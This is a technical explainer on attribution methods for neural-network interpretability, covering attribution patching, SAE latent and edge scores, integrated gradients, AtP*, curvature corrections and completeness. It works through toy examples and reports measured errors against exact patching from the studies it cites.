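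In this example, the activation vector is the hidden layer of the small network, a = (3, 3, 0), with gradient g = (2, −1, 4). A hypothetical SAE reconstructs a perfectly from two active latents, A and B, while a third, C, is inactive.

| Latent | Direction d | z | a · d | g · d | z · (g · d) | (a · d) · (g · d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.75 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.68 |
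| C | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 4.68 |

A and B have equal latent scores, and C's is zero. A has by far the highest projection score, and C comes second even though it is inactive. Since y is linear in the hidden layer, all six scores exactly match the effects of their interventions, so the two formulas differ only in what their interventions remove. A's projection score includes the part of B that points in A's direction. Erasing direction C would also set h3 to −1.44, a value that a ReLU can't produce.

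The score z · (g · d) is the right choice for measuring what a latent contributes on a given input. Doubling d and halving z leaves it unchanged but quadruples the projection score, unless d is first scaled back to length 1. The projection score is suited to estimating what would happen if a whole direction were missing.

Guo and colleagues show why the gradient factor matters. Many researchers choose latents whose activity correlates with a behaviour, then steer or ablate them to change it. In one example, the language model Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language commonly spoken in Turkey. Ablating the latent that a correlation-type method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit to the first latent was four times larger. A single backward pass closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues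 acknowledge that they picked this example after the main analysis.

The main analysis covers four pairs of models and SAEs. For single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases. A regression of the output on a · d did so in only 17–35%, which is worse than random guessing. This may be partly because the regression used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that were active only at earlier tokens.

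### Edges and sparse feature circuits

Scores for units don't say how the units work together. For that, researchers score edges, the connections from an upstream unit u to a downstream unit v. An edge score estimates how much of u's effect on the target passes through v:

edge score = (u's activation − baseline) · (derivative of v with respect to u) · (derivative of the target with respect to v)

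With zero baselines, four of the small network's edges from the inputs to the hidden neurons have nonzero scores. The edges into h3 score zero because its ReLU is inactive.

| From | Through h1 | Through h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 · 1 · 2 = 4 | 2 · 2 · (−1) = −4 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 · 1 · 2 = 2 | 1 · (−1) · (−1) = 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | −3 | 3 |

The totals match the earlier scores for inputs and hidden neurons, but the edge scores also show that x1's score of 0 comes from two effects of size 4 that cancel. A researcher who discarded x1 for its low score would also discard the two strongest connections in the network.

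In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy used this kind of estimate to score every edge between the components of a language model, with the same three passes as attribution patching. They removed the lowest-scoring edges to leave a circuit, the part of the network responsible for a behaviour. Averaged over their tasks, this recovered known circuits better than existing methods, including those that actually patched the edges.

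Marks and colleagues built circuits out of SAE latents. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They treated the latents and the SAEs' reconstruction errors as part of the model's computation, scored each one at each token, and kept those with scores above a threshold. They then scored and filtered the edges between them in the same way.

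Edge scores in a transformer need a correction because one layer's residual stream affects the next both directly and through the attention and MLP layers in between. The plain derivative includes both paths. Marks and colleagues subtract the indirect part, which is the sum over intermediate units of the derivatives along each indirect path, leaving only the direct effect.

They also had to choose how to combine scores across tokens. When every sentence followed the same template, they kept the positions separate and averaged over examples, so a latent could enter the circuit at the subject but not at the verb. For ordinary text, where the same position plays a different role in each example, they summed each latent's scores over all positions before averaging over examples.

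Marks and colleagues mainly tested their circuits on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They set everything outside the circuit to its mean activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Fewer than 100 latents explained most of this preference, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. They warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the SAE circuits could also include error terms, each of which is a whole vector.

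Scoring an edge into a latent in a later SAE requires the derivative of that SAE's encoder, unlike the latent score z · (g · d), which takes only the value z from the encoder. The later encoder can switch latents on and off abruptly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k latents with the largest positive encoder scores. Li (2026) points out in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that the usual edge scores are computed as if this selection were fixed, so they miss every latent that enters or leaves it.

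When Li zeroed one latent at a time in a pair of public SAEs for Pythia-70M, the predicted downstream changes had a median relative error of 0.739. Predicting all the encoder scores first and then repeating the selection cut the error to 0.121. Although the corrected values were more accurate for the SAE's latents, they were worse at predicting the change in the model's output on subject–verb agreement.

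*SCALAR* (2025) replaces the single derivative with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between a baseline and the activation. It uses a baseline of zero and five points for each edge, and has to repeat the calculation for every downstream latent. Averaging can detect a latent that switches on partway, which a single derivative at the end would miss.

### Circuits of plain neurons

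The figure of 1,500 neurons supported the view that neurons were a poor basis for circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that much of the gap came from which units were called neurons and how they were scored. They used the same four subject–verb agreement tasks on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 pairs of sentences per task for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. The target was the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. They kept the highest-scoring units, set the others to their means, and measured how much of the logit difference remained. They also ablated only the circuit, to check that the behaviour disappeared.

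Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of an MLP layer's output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the layer, before the final matrix mixes them. Circuits made of these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. They attribute this to the nonlinear function, which acts separately on each inner activation but not on each output entry, and so favors aligning meaningful features with single inner neurons.

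With integrated gradients as the scoring method, SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. Switching to RelP closed the rest of the gap. RelP multiplies the change in activation by a gradient, as attribution patching does, but takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model. The copy holds the attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function fixed at their values on the current input, and halves the gradient wherever two computed quantities multiply. RelP needs one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients used in the comparison needs ten.

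About 200 neurons then reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and Arora and colleagues conclude that a circuit of roughly 100 neurons is enough to control that behaviour. SAE circuits were no smaller, even though they could again include error terms. The SAEs came from the public Llama Scope collection, and results on two Gemma 2 models with different SAEs were similar. Neurons also did well without paired sentences, when the score was the activation times the RelP gradient with a baseline of zero.

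The finding is strong evidence that a small circuit doesn't require an SAE, at least for simple grammar. It is weaker evidence for the plain gradient, since a modified gradient gave the best results. The neuron counts also leave out the attention heads, which carry information from the subject to the verb. The researchers ablated only MLP neurons in these tests, so the heads kept working.

Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit, though small, still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They did find meaningful neurons in a second task, where the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used the scores to pick out 257 neurons for that question, then selected 23 by hand and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activations changed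 the model's top answer. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital for most of 50 such questions.

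## How closely the scores match real interventions

Two functions of one variable show how the estimate fails. The first, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). Here y equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1, like the earlier example of min(x, 5). This flattening is called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the score is 0, although setting x to zero would lower y by 1.

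The second function is y = a² at a = 3. Its gradient there is 6, so the score is 3 · 6 = 18. Ablating a to 0 lowers y from 9 to 0, so the true contribution is 9. The score is twice that because it uses the slope at a = 3, and the slope shrinks as a approaches 0.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the activation a with the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline b to a:

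score = (a − b) · (average gradient between b and a)

In the first function, the slope is 1 along half the line and 0 along the other half. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 2 · 0.5 = 1, which is the correct contribution. In the second, the slope rises evenly from 0 to 6, so the average is 3 and the score is 3 · 3 = 9, which is also correct.

According to Sundararajan and colleagues, approximating the average for a network's inputs takes 20 to 300 steps along the line. Each step needs its own gradient evaluation.

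With more than one unit, the result depends on whether the units move along the line separately or together. With enough steps, moving one unit while the others stay fixed gives the exact effect of ablating or patching it, as the identity from Ancona and colleagues implies. This is useful for checking other estimates, but each unit needs its own path, and ten gradient evaluations take much more computation than the single forward pass that would measure the effect directly.

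Sundararajan and colleagues define integrated gradients by moving all the units together. This gives every score from one set of gradients, but the scores no longer estimate the effect of ablating one unit at a time. In the small network, the same ReLUs stay active along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so the gradients are constant and the scores are still 0 for x1 and 3 for x2. The line does not pass through (0, 1), where h3 switches on, so the score for x1 misses the effect of 3 that ablating x1 would have. With the second input, (1, 2), as the baseline, patching each input alone gives 0 and −3, while integrated gradients gives −2 and −5. Changing both inputs together adds a further −4, which integrated gradients splits equally between them.

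EAP-IG applies the same idea to edge patching. It moves all the upstream activations together from their values on one prompt to their values on the other, and averages the gradients along the way. The number of passes depends on the number of steps, not the number of edges. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares EAP-IG with plain edge attribution on MIB, a benchmark that builds circuits from the highest-scoring edges. EAP-IG's circuits recovered more of the model's performance in all six settings. A second measure tracks how far a circuit's behaviour deviates from the full model's. On this measure, EAP-IG's circuits deviated less in the three settings with GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 but more in the three with Gemma 2.

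Choosing a baseline is harder for hidden layers than for inputs. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that recommends integrated gradients for measuring how strongly features in adjacent layers interact, leaves the choice open. If every layer's baseline is its mean activation, the later layer's baseline usually differs from what that layer would compute from the earlier layer's baseline. Zero baselines have the same problem with some nonlinear functions, such as the sigmoid, which maps 0 to 0.5. A commenter on the post doubted that the derivative at the baseline should count at all. It has to count for estimating the effect of removing a unit, because removal moves the unit to its baseline, but the objection makes sense if the goal is to learn how the network responds near its current state.

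### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching gives important units scores near zero. Their version of the method, AtP*, includes a fix for each.

The first reason is saturation inside attention heads. A head compares a query vector with a key vector for each token, and a softmax turns the resulting match scores into attention weights. If only one key changes, its token's weight is a sigmoid function of its match score, and a sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a patch moves the sigmoid's argument from 6 to −6. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate predicts a fall of 0.03.

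AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to them, so the linear approximation begins after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The second reason is that a unit's direct effect on the target, through the residual stream, can partly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If the indirect effect is misestimated as −9.9, a 10% error, the estimated total falls to 0.1.

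To deal with this, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. This step, called GradDrop, works because blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect visible. Similarly, blocking h1 or h2 in the small network would give x1 a score of −4 or 4 instead of 0. GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half that much computation if the program reuses intermediate results.

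Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that GradDrop raised from very low rankings. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation can't explain its low ranking.

The AtP* paper tested the methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One pair of prompts asked for the country of Barcelona and, in the altered version, of Beijing. Each method was judged by the number of forward passes needed to compute its estimates and then patch units in the estimated order until all the units with the largest true effects were found. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than alternatives such as patching random subsets or blocks of units, and AtP* needed fewer still. Attribution patching was only somewhat less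 effective on a pair of unrelated text passages, so its success doesn't seem to depend on carefully matched prompts.

Averaging over many prompt pairs made GradDrop less useful, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't on another. Kramár and colleagues suggest full AtP* for a single pair. For many pairs, they suggest only the softmax fix for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons. They judged the estimates by rank and presented no evidence on how close the values were to those from real interventions.

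### Correcting for curvature

A further repair estimates how fast the slope is changing. Let δ be the displacement from the unit's present activation to its replacement. Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion gives

change in the target ≈ g · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a single number, the new term is half the second derivative times δ². In the case of y = a², the gradient is 6, the second derivative is 2 and δ is −3, so the estimated change is −18 + 9 = −9. The contribution is therefore 9, which is exact because a² has no higher-order terms.

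A Hessian can be far too large to write out, but the formula uses only its product with δ. A program can compute this Hessian-vector product (HVP) by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with δ, and differentiating that in a second backward pass. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that the whole procedure took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

The correction doesn't help with y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), since the second derivative at x = 2 is also 0. A multi-step version divides the displacement into K equal steps and computes a corrected estimate at the start of each. With five steps from 2 to 0, the slopes are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the estimated contribution is 0.8, compared with the true value of 1. For smooth functions, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². This applies to GELU and SiLU, the smooth relatives of ReLU used in many language models, but not to ReLU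 itself.

The correction is meant to take little computation, but patching a unit exactly takes only one forward pass, so the correction is useful only if one computation covers many units. Zhang and Wang describe multiplying the Hessian by the displacements of all the units together, then reading off each unit's part. Taken literally, that part includes interactions with the other units, which separate patching doesn't. For example, if y = a · b with a = b = 1, the plain estimate for removing a is exactly right at −1, but the batched correction would change it to −0.5. Their measured gains suggest that such terms are often small or that the experiments avoided them, but a user should check whether the terms matter in their own case.

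### Measured errors in language models

Zhang and Wang compared estimates with exact patching in five model families: GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The models had between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. The tasks were

- indirect-object identification (IOI), which uses sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bag, with a name swapped in the altered prompt
- Greater-Than, where a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" needs a later year
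- factual completion

For the last two tasks, the altered prompt had a random token in one position. The target was always the log-probability of the correct next token.

The table gives the average absolute error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients here varies one head's activation at a time.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step HVP | Five-step HVP | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
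|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | not run |
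| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run |

Zhang and Wang also report errors of 7.41% and 0.62% for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, but a note on these results says the task doesn't work with Gemma's tokenizer.

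The error of attribution patching depended more on the task than on model size. It was 15–22% on IOI and 42–69% on factual completion. The one-step correction reduced the error in every row except IOI with Pythia-410M, where it more than doubled the error because the displacement was too large for a single second-order step. Using five steps brought the error below that of plain attribution patching.

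With enough steps, integrated gradients should match exact patching, but the table shows errors of 32–64% on factual completion. Adding steps didn't reduce the error on IOI with Pythia-410M, which was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. Perhaps the slope changes too abruptly for 35 steps to capture, or perhaps the gradient and patching runs differed in some other way. If the runs did differ, the table overstates the error from the linear approximation.

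The type of unit also matters. For Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report these median relative errors over all the units they sampled, not just the most important ones:

| Unit | Attribution patching | One-step HVP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, after its nonlinear function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron, before its nonlinear function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Whole residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

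The typical head's estimate was therefore close even in a model where the estimates for the five most important heads had large errors. The estimates were closer still for SAE latents at two layers of GPT-2, where attribution patching and exact patching had a correlation of at least 0.9996 on IOI.

### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of a unit rather than from the unit's own nonlinear function. They compared each neuron's local curvature, the second derivative of its own function, with the target's curvature through the whole network. The whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. A correction based on local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

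The comparison leaves out a factor, however. Let z be the sum inside a neuron, a = f(z) its activation, and M the target. By the chain rule, the second derivative of M with respect to z is

f″(z) · (dM/da) + f′(z)² · (d²M/da²)

The first term, the local contribution, includes the gradient dM/da, which varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron. Zhang and Wang used f″(z) without this factor, so we would expect a weak correlation and a poor correction even if local curvature mattered a great deal.

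The error rates reported by Kramár and colleagues suggest that a neuron's own nonlinear function affects the accuracy of its score. Patching a neuron before this function has the same effect as patching it afterwards, and the downstream network is the same in both cases. The two estimates differ only in whether they include the function, yet the median error was 35.2% before it and 4.3% after it. The two samples of neurons differed in size, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. This is less of a concern for attention head outputs, which pass into the residual stream without a nonlinear function of their own. For neurons, it is better to score the activation after the nonlinear function, as Kramár and colleagues do.

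To identify untrustworthy estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature correction by the size of the first-order estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |g · δ|)

Despite the measure's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. For y = a², the value is 9/18 = 0.5, and the estimate is wrong by half its own size. For the saturated function, the denominator is zero. Zhang and Wang treat such cases as infinitely unreliable, which correctly flags the unit. But the one-step correction is also zero, so the unit needs exact patching.

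Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the reliability score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the true relative error. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the units, including 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad, but these figures imply that only about 3% of the unflagged ones were, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

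Correcting only the flagged units saves computation, but the gain depends on the threshold. On IOI in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every head, with 28% of the computation. In three other models, a threshold of 0.3 reduced the median error by only 10–30%.

Zhang and Wang also compared their HVP correction with AtP* on Pythia-410M. For attention heads, AtP* reduced the median error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the HVP correction reduced it to 1.0%. For neurons before their nonlinear function, the error was 33.8% with AtP* and 11.7% with the HVP correction. This isn't a strong test of AtP*, because Zhang and Wang had to write their own version of it. They also scored the outputs of heads, while the softmax fix in AtP* applies to queries and keys.

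### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues correct the estimates without computing any curvature. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on many units having errors in the same direction on the same prompt. It uses patching to measure the exact effects of a small sample of units that covers the range of estimated effects, then adds the sample's median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses the remaining measurements on the units with the largest estimates.

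In MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B, correcting the estimates with the median error from a sample reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same running time only to check the largest estimates. The reduction was 11–24% for Qwen3-14B and 14–18% for Qwen3-32B. The sample has to be representative, because taking the median error from the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

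A second version of Guided-AP learns each unit's usual error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the unit's average effect on new ones. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75–79% in two Qwen models, without exact measurements on the new prompts. But on IOI it increased the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B, which Zhang and colleagues think is probably because the calibration measurements favoured units with large estimates. Where the correction helps, they project that it must be used on 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saves as much computation as calibration used.

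### A model in which scores and patching disagreed

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, report a clear case where the scores fail to match real interventions. Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The study altered the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right" or an object's name with a synonym. It then measured how patching the attention output at different layers of the part of the model that generates movements changed the target, which was the error in the predicted movement.

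Attribution patching and exact patching had a correlation of 0.946 for one model, GR00T N1.7, but 0.089 for the other, π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). The rank correlation for π0.5 was 0.097, so the scores didn't give a usable order either.

Instructions involving a change of direction caused some of the worst disagreements. In several layers of π0.5, attribution patching predicted effects close to zero or slightly positive, while exact patching found strongly negative ones. Excluding these instructions raised the rank correlation to only 0.251.

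Patching a layer's whole attention output is a larger change than patching a head or neuron, so a linear estimate may well be less accurate. That can't fully explain the difference in agreement between the two models, because the units were of the same type in both. The models also differ in how the instruction reaches the movement generator, but Wulff and Cangelosi didn't isolate the cause. Their result shows that good agreement in one model is weak evidence about another, even with similar tasks and units.

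### When the ranking is right but the values are wrong

Scores can be wrong and still rank units correctly, as long as the errors preserve the order of the true effects. Suppose three units with activations 3, 2 and 1 contribute a² each. Their true effects are 9, 4 and 1, and their scores are 18, 8 and 2. Every score is double the true effect, but the ranking is correct. A fourth unit that contributes linearly and has a true effect of 10 also has a score of 10, which ranks it below the unit with a true effect of 9. Units with different kinds of nonlinearity are therefore more likely to be ranked in the wrong order than units whose scores are all wrong in the same way.

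If every score is within e of the unit's true effect, any two units whose true effects differ by more than 2e will be ranked in the right order. Units with much larger effects than the rest can therefore still rank highest when errors are large, but even small errors can reorder units with similar effects. Adding the same error to every score doesn't change the order of the signed scores, though it can change the order of their absolute values.

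For Gemma-2-2B on factual completion, the scores were a reasonable guide to which heads usually matter, but were poor at identifying those that matter on a given prompt. The error on the model's five most important heads was 51.71%. But when Zhang and Wang averaged the size of each head's score over prompts, the ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.719 with the true one (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). On individual prompts, the five highest-scoring heads included on average only 47.3% of the true top five.

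### How much agreement a first filter needs

Scores used only to choose which units to patch are good enough if a list of the highest-scoring units, short enough to patch, includes nearly all the units with large true effects. A correlation over all units can't show this because it also depends on the order of the many units with almost no effect.

How long the list must be depends on the worst misses. In GPT-2 on IOI, attribution patching's top 20 heads included 95% of the 20 most important ones. But one head, which detects repeated names, had a true effect of 0.765 and an estimate of only 0.174. It ranked 7th by exact patching and 27th by its score, so the list would have needed at least 27 heads to include it. The reliability score flagged this head, with a value of 1.32, and the one-step correction moved it up to 12th. GPT-2 has only 144 heads, so it would be simplest to patch them all.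 Filtering is more useful for neurons, which are far more numerous.

None of these studies sets a minimum level of agreement that suits every model. For π0.5, agreement was so poor that only patching every layer would have been safe. In other cases, researchers can test the filter on the model, task and type of unit they are studying. Kramár and colleagues do this by repeatedly patching random subsets of units. For each unit that didn't make the list, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the filter could have missed. The test assumes that the effects of patched units roughly add up, so it may miss a unit that matters only in combination with others. If the limit is too high to be useful, researchers can lengthen the list, or patch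 more subsets to tighten the limit.

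## When the scores add up to the output

On the input x1 = 2, x2 = 1, the small network's output is 3. Its input scores are 0 and 3, and its hidden scores are 6, −3 and 0, so both sets sum to the output. Researchers call this property completeness, or conservation when it holds at every layer. It lets them read the scores as shares of the output. The effects of ablating one unit at a time generally don't sum to the output, as the small network's inputs showed.

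Whether gradient-times-activation scores are complete depends on how the output changes when all the units grow in proportion.

### Euler's theorem

A function f is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number c multiplies its output by c to the power k:

f(c · x) = cᵏ · f(x)

Differentiate both sides with respect to c. By the chain rule, the left side becomes the sum of each xᵢ times the derivative of f with respect to its i-th input, taken at the point c · x. The right side becomes k · cᵏ⁻¹ · f(x). Setting c = 1 gives Euler's theorem:

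x₁ · ∂f/∂x₁ + x₂ · ∂f/∂x₂ + … = k · f(x)

Each term on the left is a score with a zero baseline, so the scores sum to k times the output. For example, if raising every unit by 1% raises the output by 1%, the scores sum to the output. If it raises the output by about 2%, they sum to twice the output, and if it doesn't change the output, they sum to zero.

A ReLU network without biases has degree 1. Doubling the numbers in a weighted sum doubles the sum, and doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. Doubling the small network's inputs to (4, 2) therefore doubles its output to 6. The theorem also applies to the hidden layer, because the rest of the network is itself a ReLU network without biases. This is why the two layers have the same total.

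*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) uses homogeneity to connect these scores with integrated gradients. If f has degree k, its gradient has degree k − 1. At a fraction α of the way from zero to the input, the gradient is therefore αᵏ⁻¹ times its value at the input, and the average of αᵏ⁻¹ along the line is 1/k. Integrated gradients from zero therefore equals gradient × input divided by k. A ReLU network without biases has degree 1, so the two methods give equal scores. For y = a², which has degree 2, gradient × input at a = 3 is 18 and integrated gradients is 9.

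### What biases do to the sum

Suppose h1 has a bias of −1, so that h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). On the same input, h1 falls from 3 to 2 and the output falls from 3 to 1. No ReLU switches on or off, so the input gradients and scores stay the same. The scores still sum to 3, which is 2 more than the output.

The bias accounts for the gap. The derivative of y with respect to the bias is 2, and multiplying this by the bias itself gives a score of −2. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the same correction works for any ReLU network:

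output = sum of (input · gradient) + sum of (bias · gradient)

The proof treats the biases as extra inputs. Multiplying the inputs and all the biases by c multiplies every sum in the network by c. The output is therefore homogeneous of degree 1 in the inputs and biases together, so Euler's theorem applies.

Only the biases between the scored units and the output affect the total. In the altered network, the hidden scores of 4, −3 and 0 sum to the new output of 1 because the value of h1 already includes its bias.

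Some biases are implicit, such as those in batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales activations using averages stored during training that act as constants. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones. For a smooth nonlinear function, they also count the intercept of the tangent line as a bias. Including all these biases makes the scores complete for any network, but only because everything the gradient leaves out is defined as a bias.

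Bias scores can also include effects that most people would credit to the input. The saturated function y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has two constants, one inside the ReLU and one outside. At x = 2, the input and the inner constant both score 0 and the outer constant scores 1, even though setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer using bias scores to choosing a baseline because the result then depends only on the function and the input.

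Integrated gradients instead spreads the bias's effect over the two inputs. In the altered small network, h1 is off for the first third of the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). Averaging the gradients along the line gives scores of −1.33 for x1 and 2.33 for x2, which sum to 1 without a separate score for the bias.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that input scores can't, in general, satisfy both completeness and what they call weak dependence, which requires the scores to stay the same within any region where the network behaves as one linear function. Such a function has one weight for each of its D inputs and one bias, and D fixed scores can't encode all D + 1 numbers. Of the two properties, the plain gradient has only weak dependence and integrated gradients has only completeness. The full-gradient representation has both because it includes a score for every bias as well as the input gradients.

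In an image classifier, the bias scores for each channel form a map, so they can be combined with the input scores into a single heat map. Srinivas and Fleuret report that these heat maps did better than existing methods in two tests, one that removes pixels and one that also retrains the network afterwards.

### Networks trained without biases

Leaving out the biases also closes the gap. Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on the ImageNet photograph collection, each with and without biases. The table gives top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label was among the network's five best guesses) and the average relative difference between gradient × input and integrated gradients from zero.

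| | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with biases | 79.21% | 90.44% | 92.56% |
| Accuracy without biases | 78.54% | 90.25% | 91.12% |
| Difference between methods, with biases | 79.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| Difference between methods, without biases | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The researchers trained only one network of each kind, so chance may explain part of the drop. The remaining differences between the methods come from approximating the average gradient with a finite number of steps.

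In a network without biases, multiplying an image by 0.3 multiplies every logit and score by 0.3, so reducing the contrast this way doesn't change the predicted class. When Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast of the test images, the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply, while the version without biases was unaffected. However, a network without biases must output zero for an all-zero input, and its scores are measured against a zero baseline even where another would be more suitable.

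The main benefit is speed during training. Some training methods penalise a network for relying on unwanted features, so they must compute scores at every step. Hesse and colleagues measured 0.0086 seconds per step for gradient × input on a ResNet-50 without biases. A method that averages gradients over 32 samples took 1.12 seconds, about 130 times as long.

This approach doesn't help explain an existing network, because the version without biases is a new network with different weights. It also isn't enough for transformers, which contain operations with degrees other than 1.

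### Products, normalisation and attention

A product u · v has degree 2, so the scores of its factors add up to twice the output. If u = 3 and v = 2, the output is 6 and each factor scores 6, for a total of 12. Each score correctly estimates the effect of ablating that factor, because setting either one to zero makes the whole product zero, but the total includes the same 6 twice. Such products occur in the MLP layers of many language models, where one set of activations acts as a gate that scales another.

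A normalisation layer has degree 0. It divides an activation vector by a measure of the vector's size, so doubling the vector doesn't change the result. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). If the output is the first entry, 0.6, its gradients with respect to the original entries are 0.128 and −0.096. The scores are then 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to 0. The second score is negative because raising the second entry increases the length, which reduces the output. If the length is held constant at 5, the gradients become 0.2 and 0, and the scores become 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output.

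Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculated how LayerNorm, a common normalisation layer, changes the total score. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by √(variance + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The scores before the layer sum to ε/(ε + variance) times the sum of the scores after it. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, the sum before the layer is about 1/100,000 of the sum after it.

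In a transformer that normalises the residual stream just before the unembedding, the scores for the entries of the final stream sum to almost zero, whatever the logit's value. The final stream is the sum of the token's embedding and all the layers' outputs, so the scores for their direct effects also sum to almost zero. If some of these components get positive scores, others must therefore get negative ones.

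In an attention head, a token affects the output both directly and by changing the attention weights. Suppose each token's embedding is a single number. The head attends to two tokens with values 1 and 0, and the query comes from a third token with value 1. If each match score is the query token's value times the attended token's value, the scores are 1 and 0, and the softmax gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269. The head's output is 0.731 · 1 + 0.269 · 0 = 0.731. Gradient × input gives 0.928 to the first attended token, 0 to the second and 0.197 to the query token, for a total of about 1.12 instead of 0.731.

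Ali and colleagues derived a formula for this excess, which depends on the attention-weighted covariance between the match scores and the token embeddings. In the example, the covariance is 0.197, and the attribution scores add up to more than the output by twice that amount. Holding the attention weights constant removes the excess.

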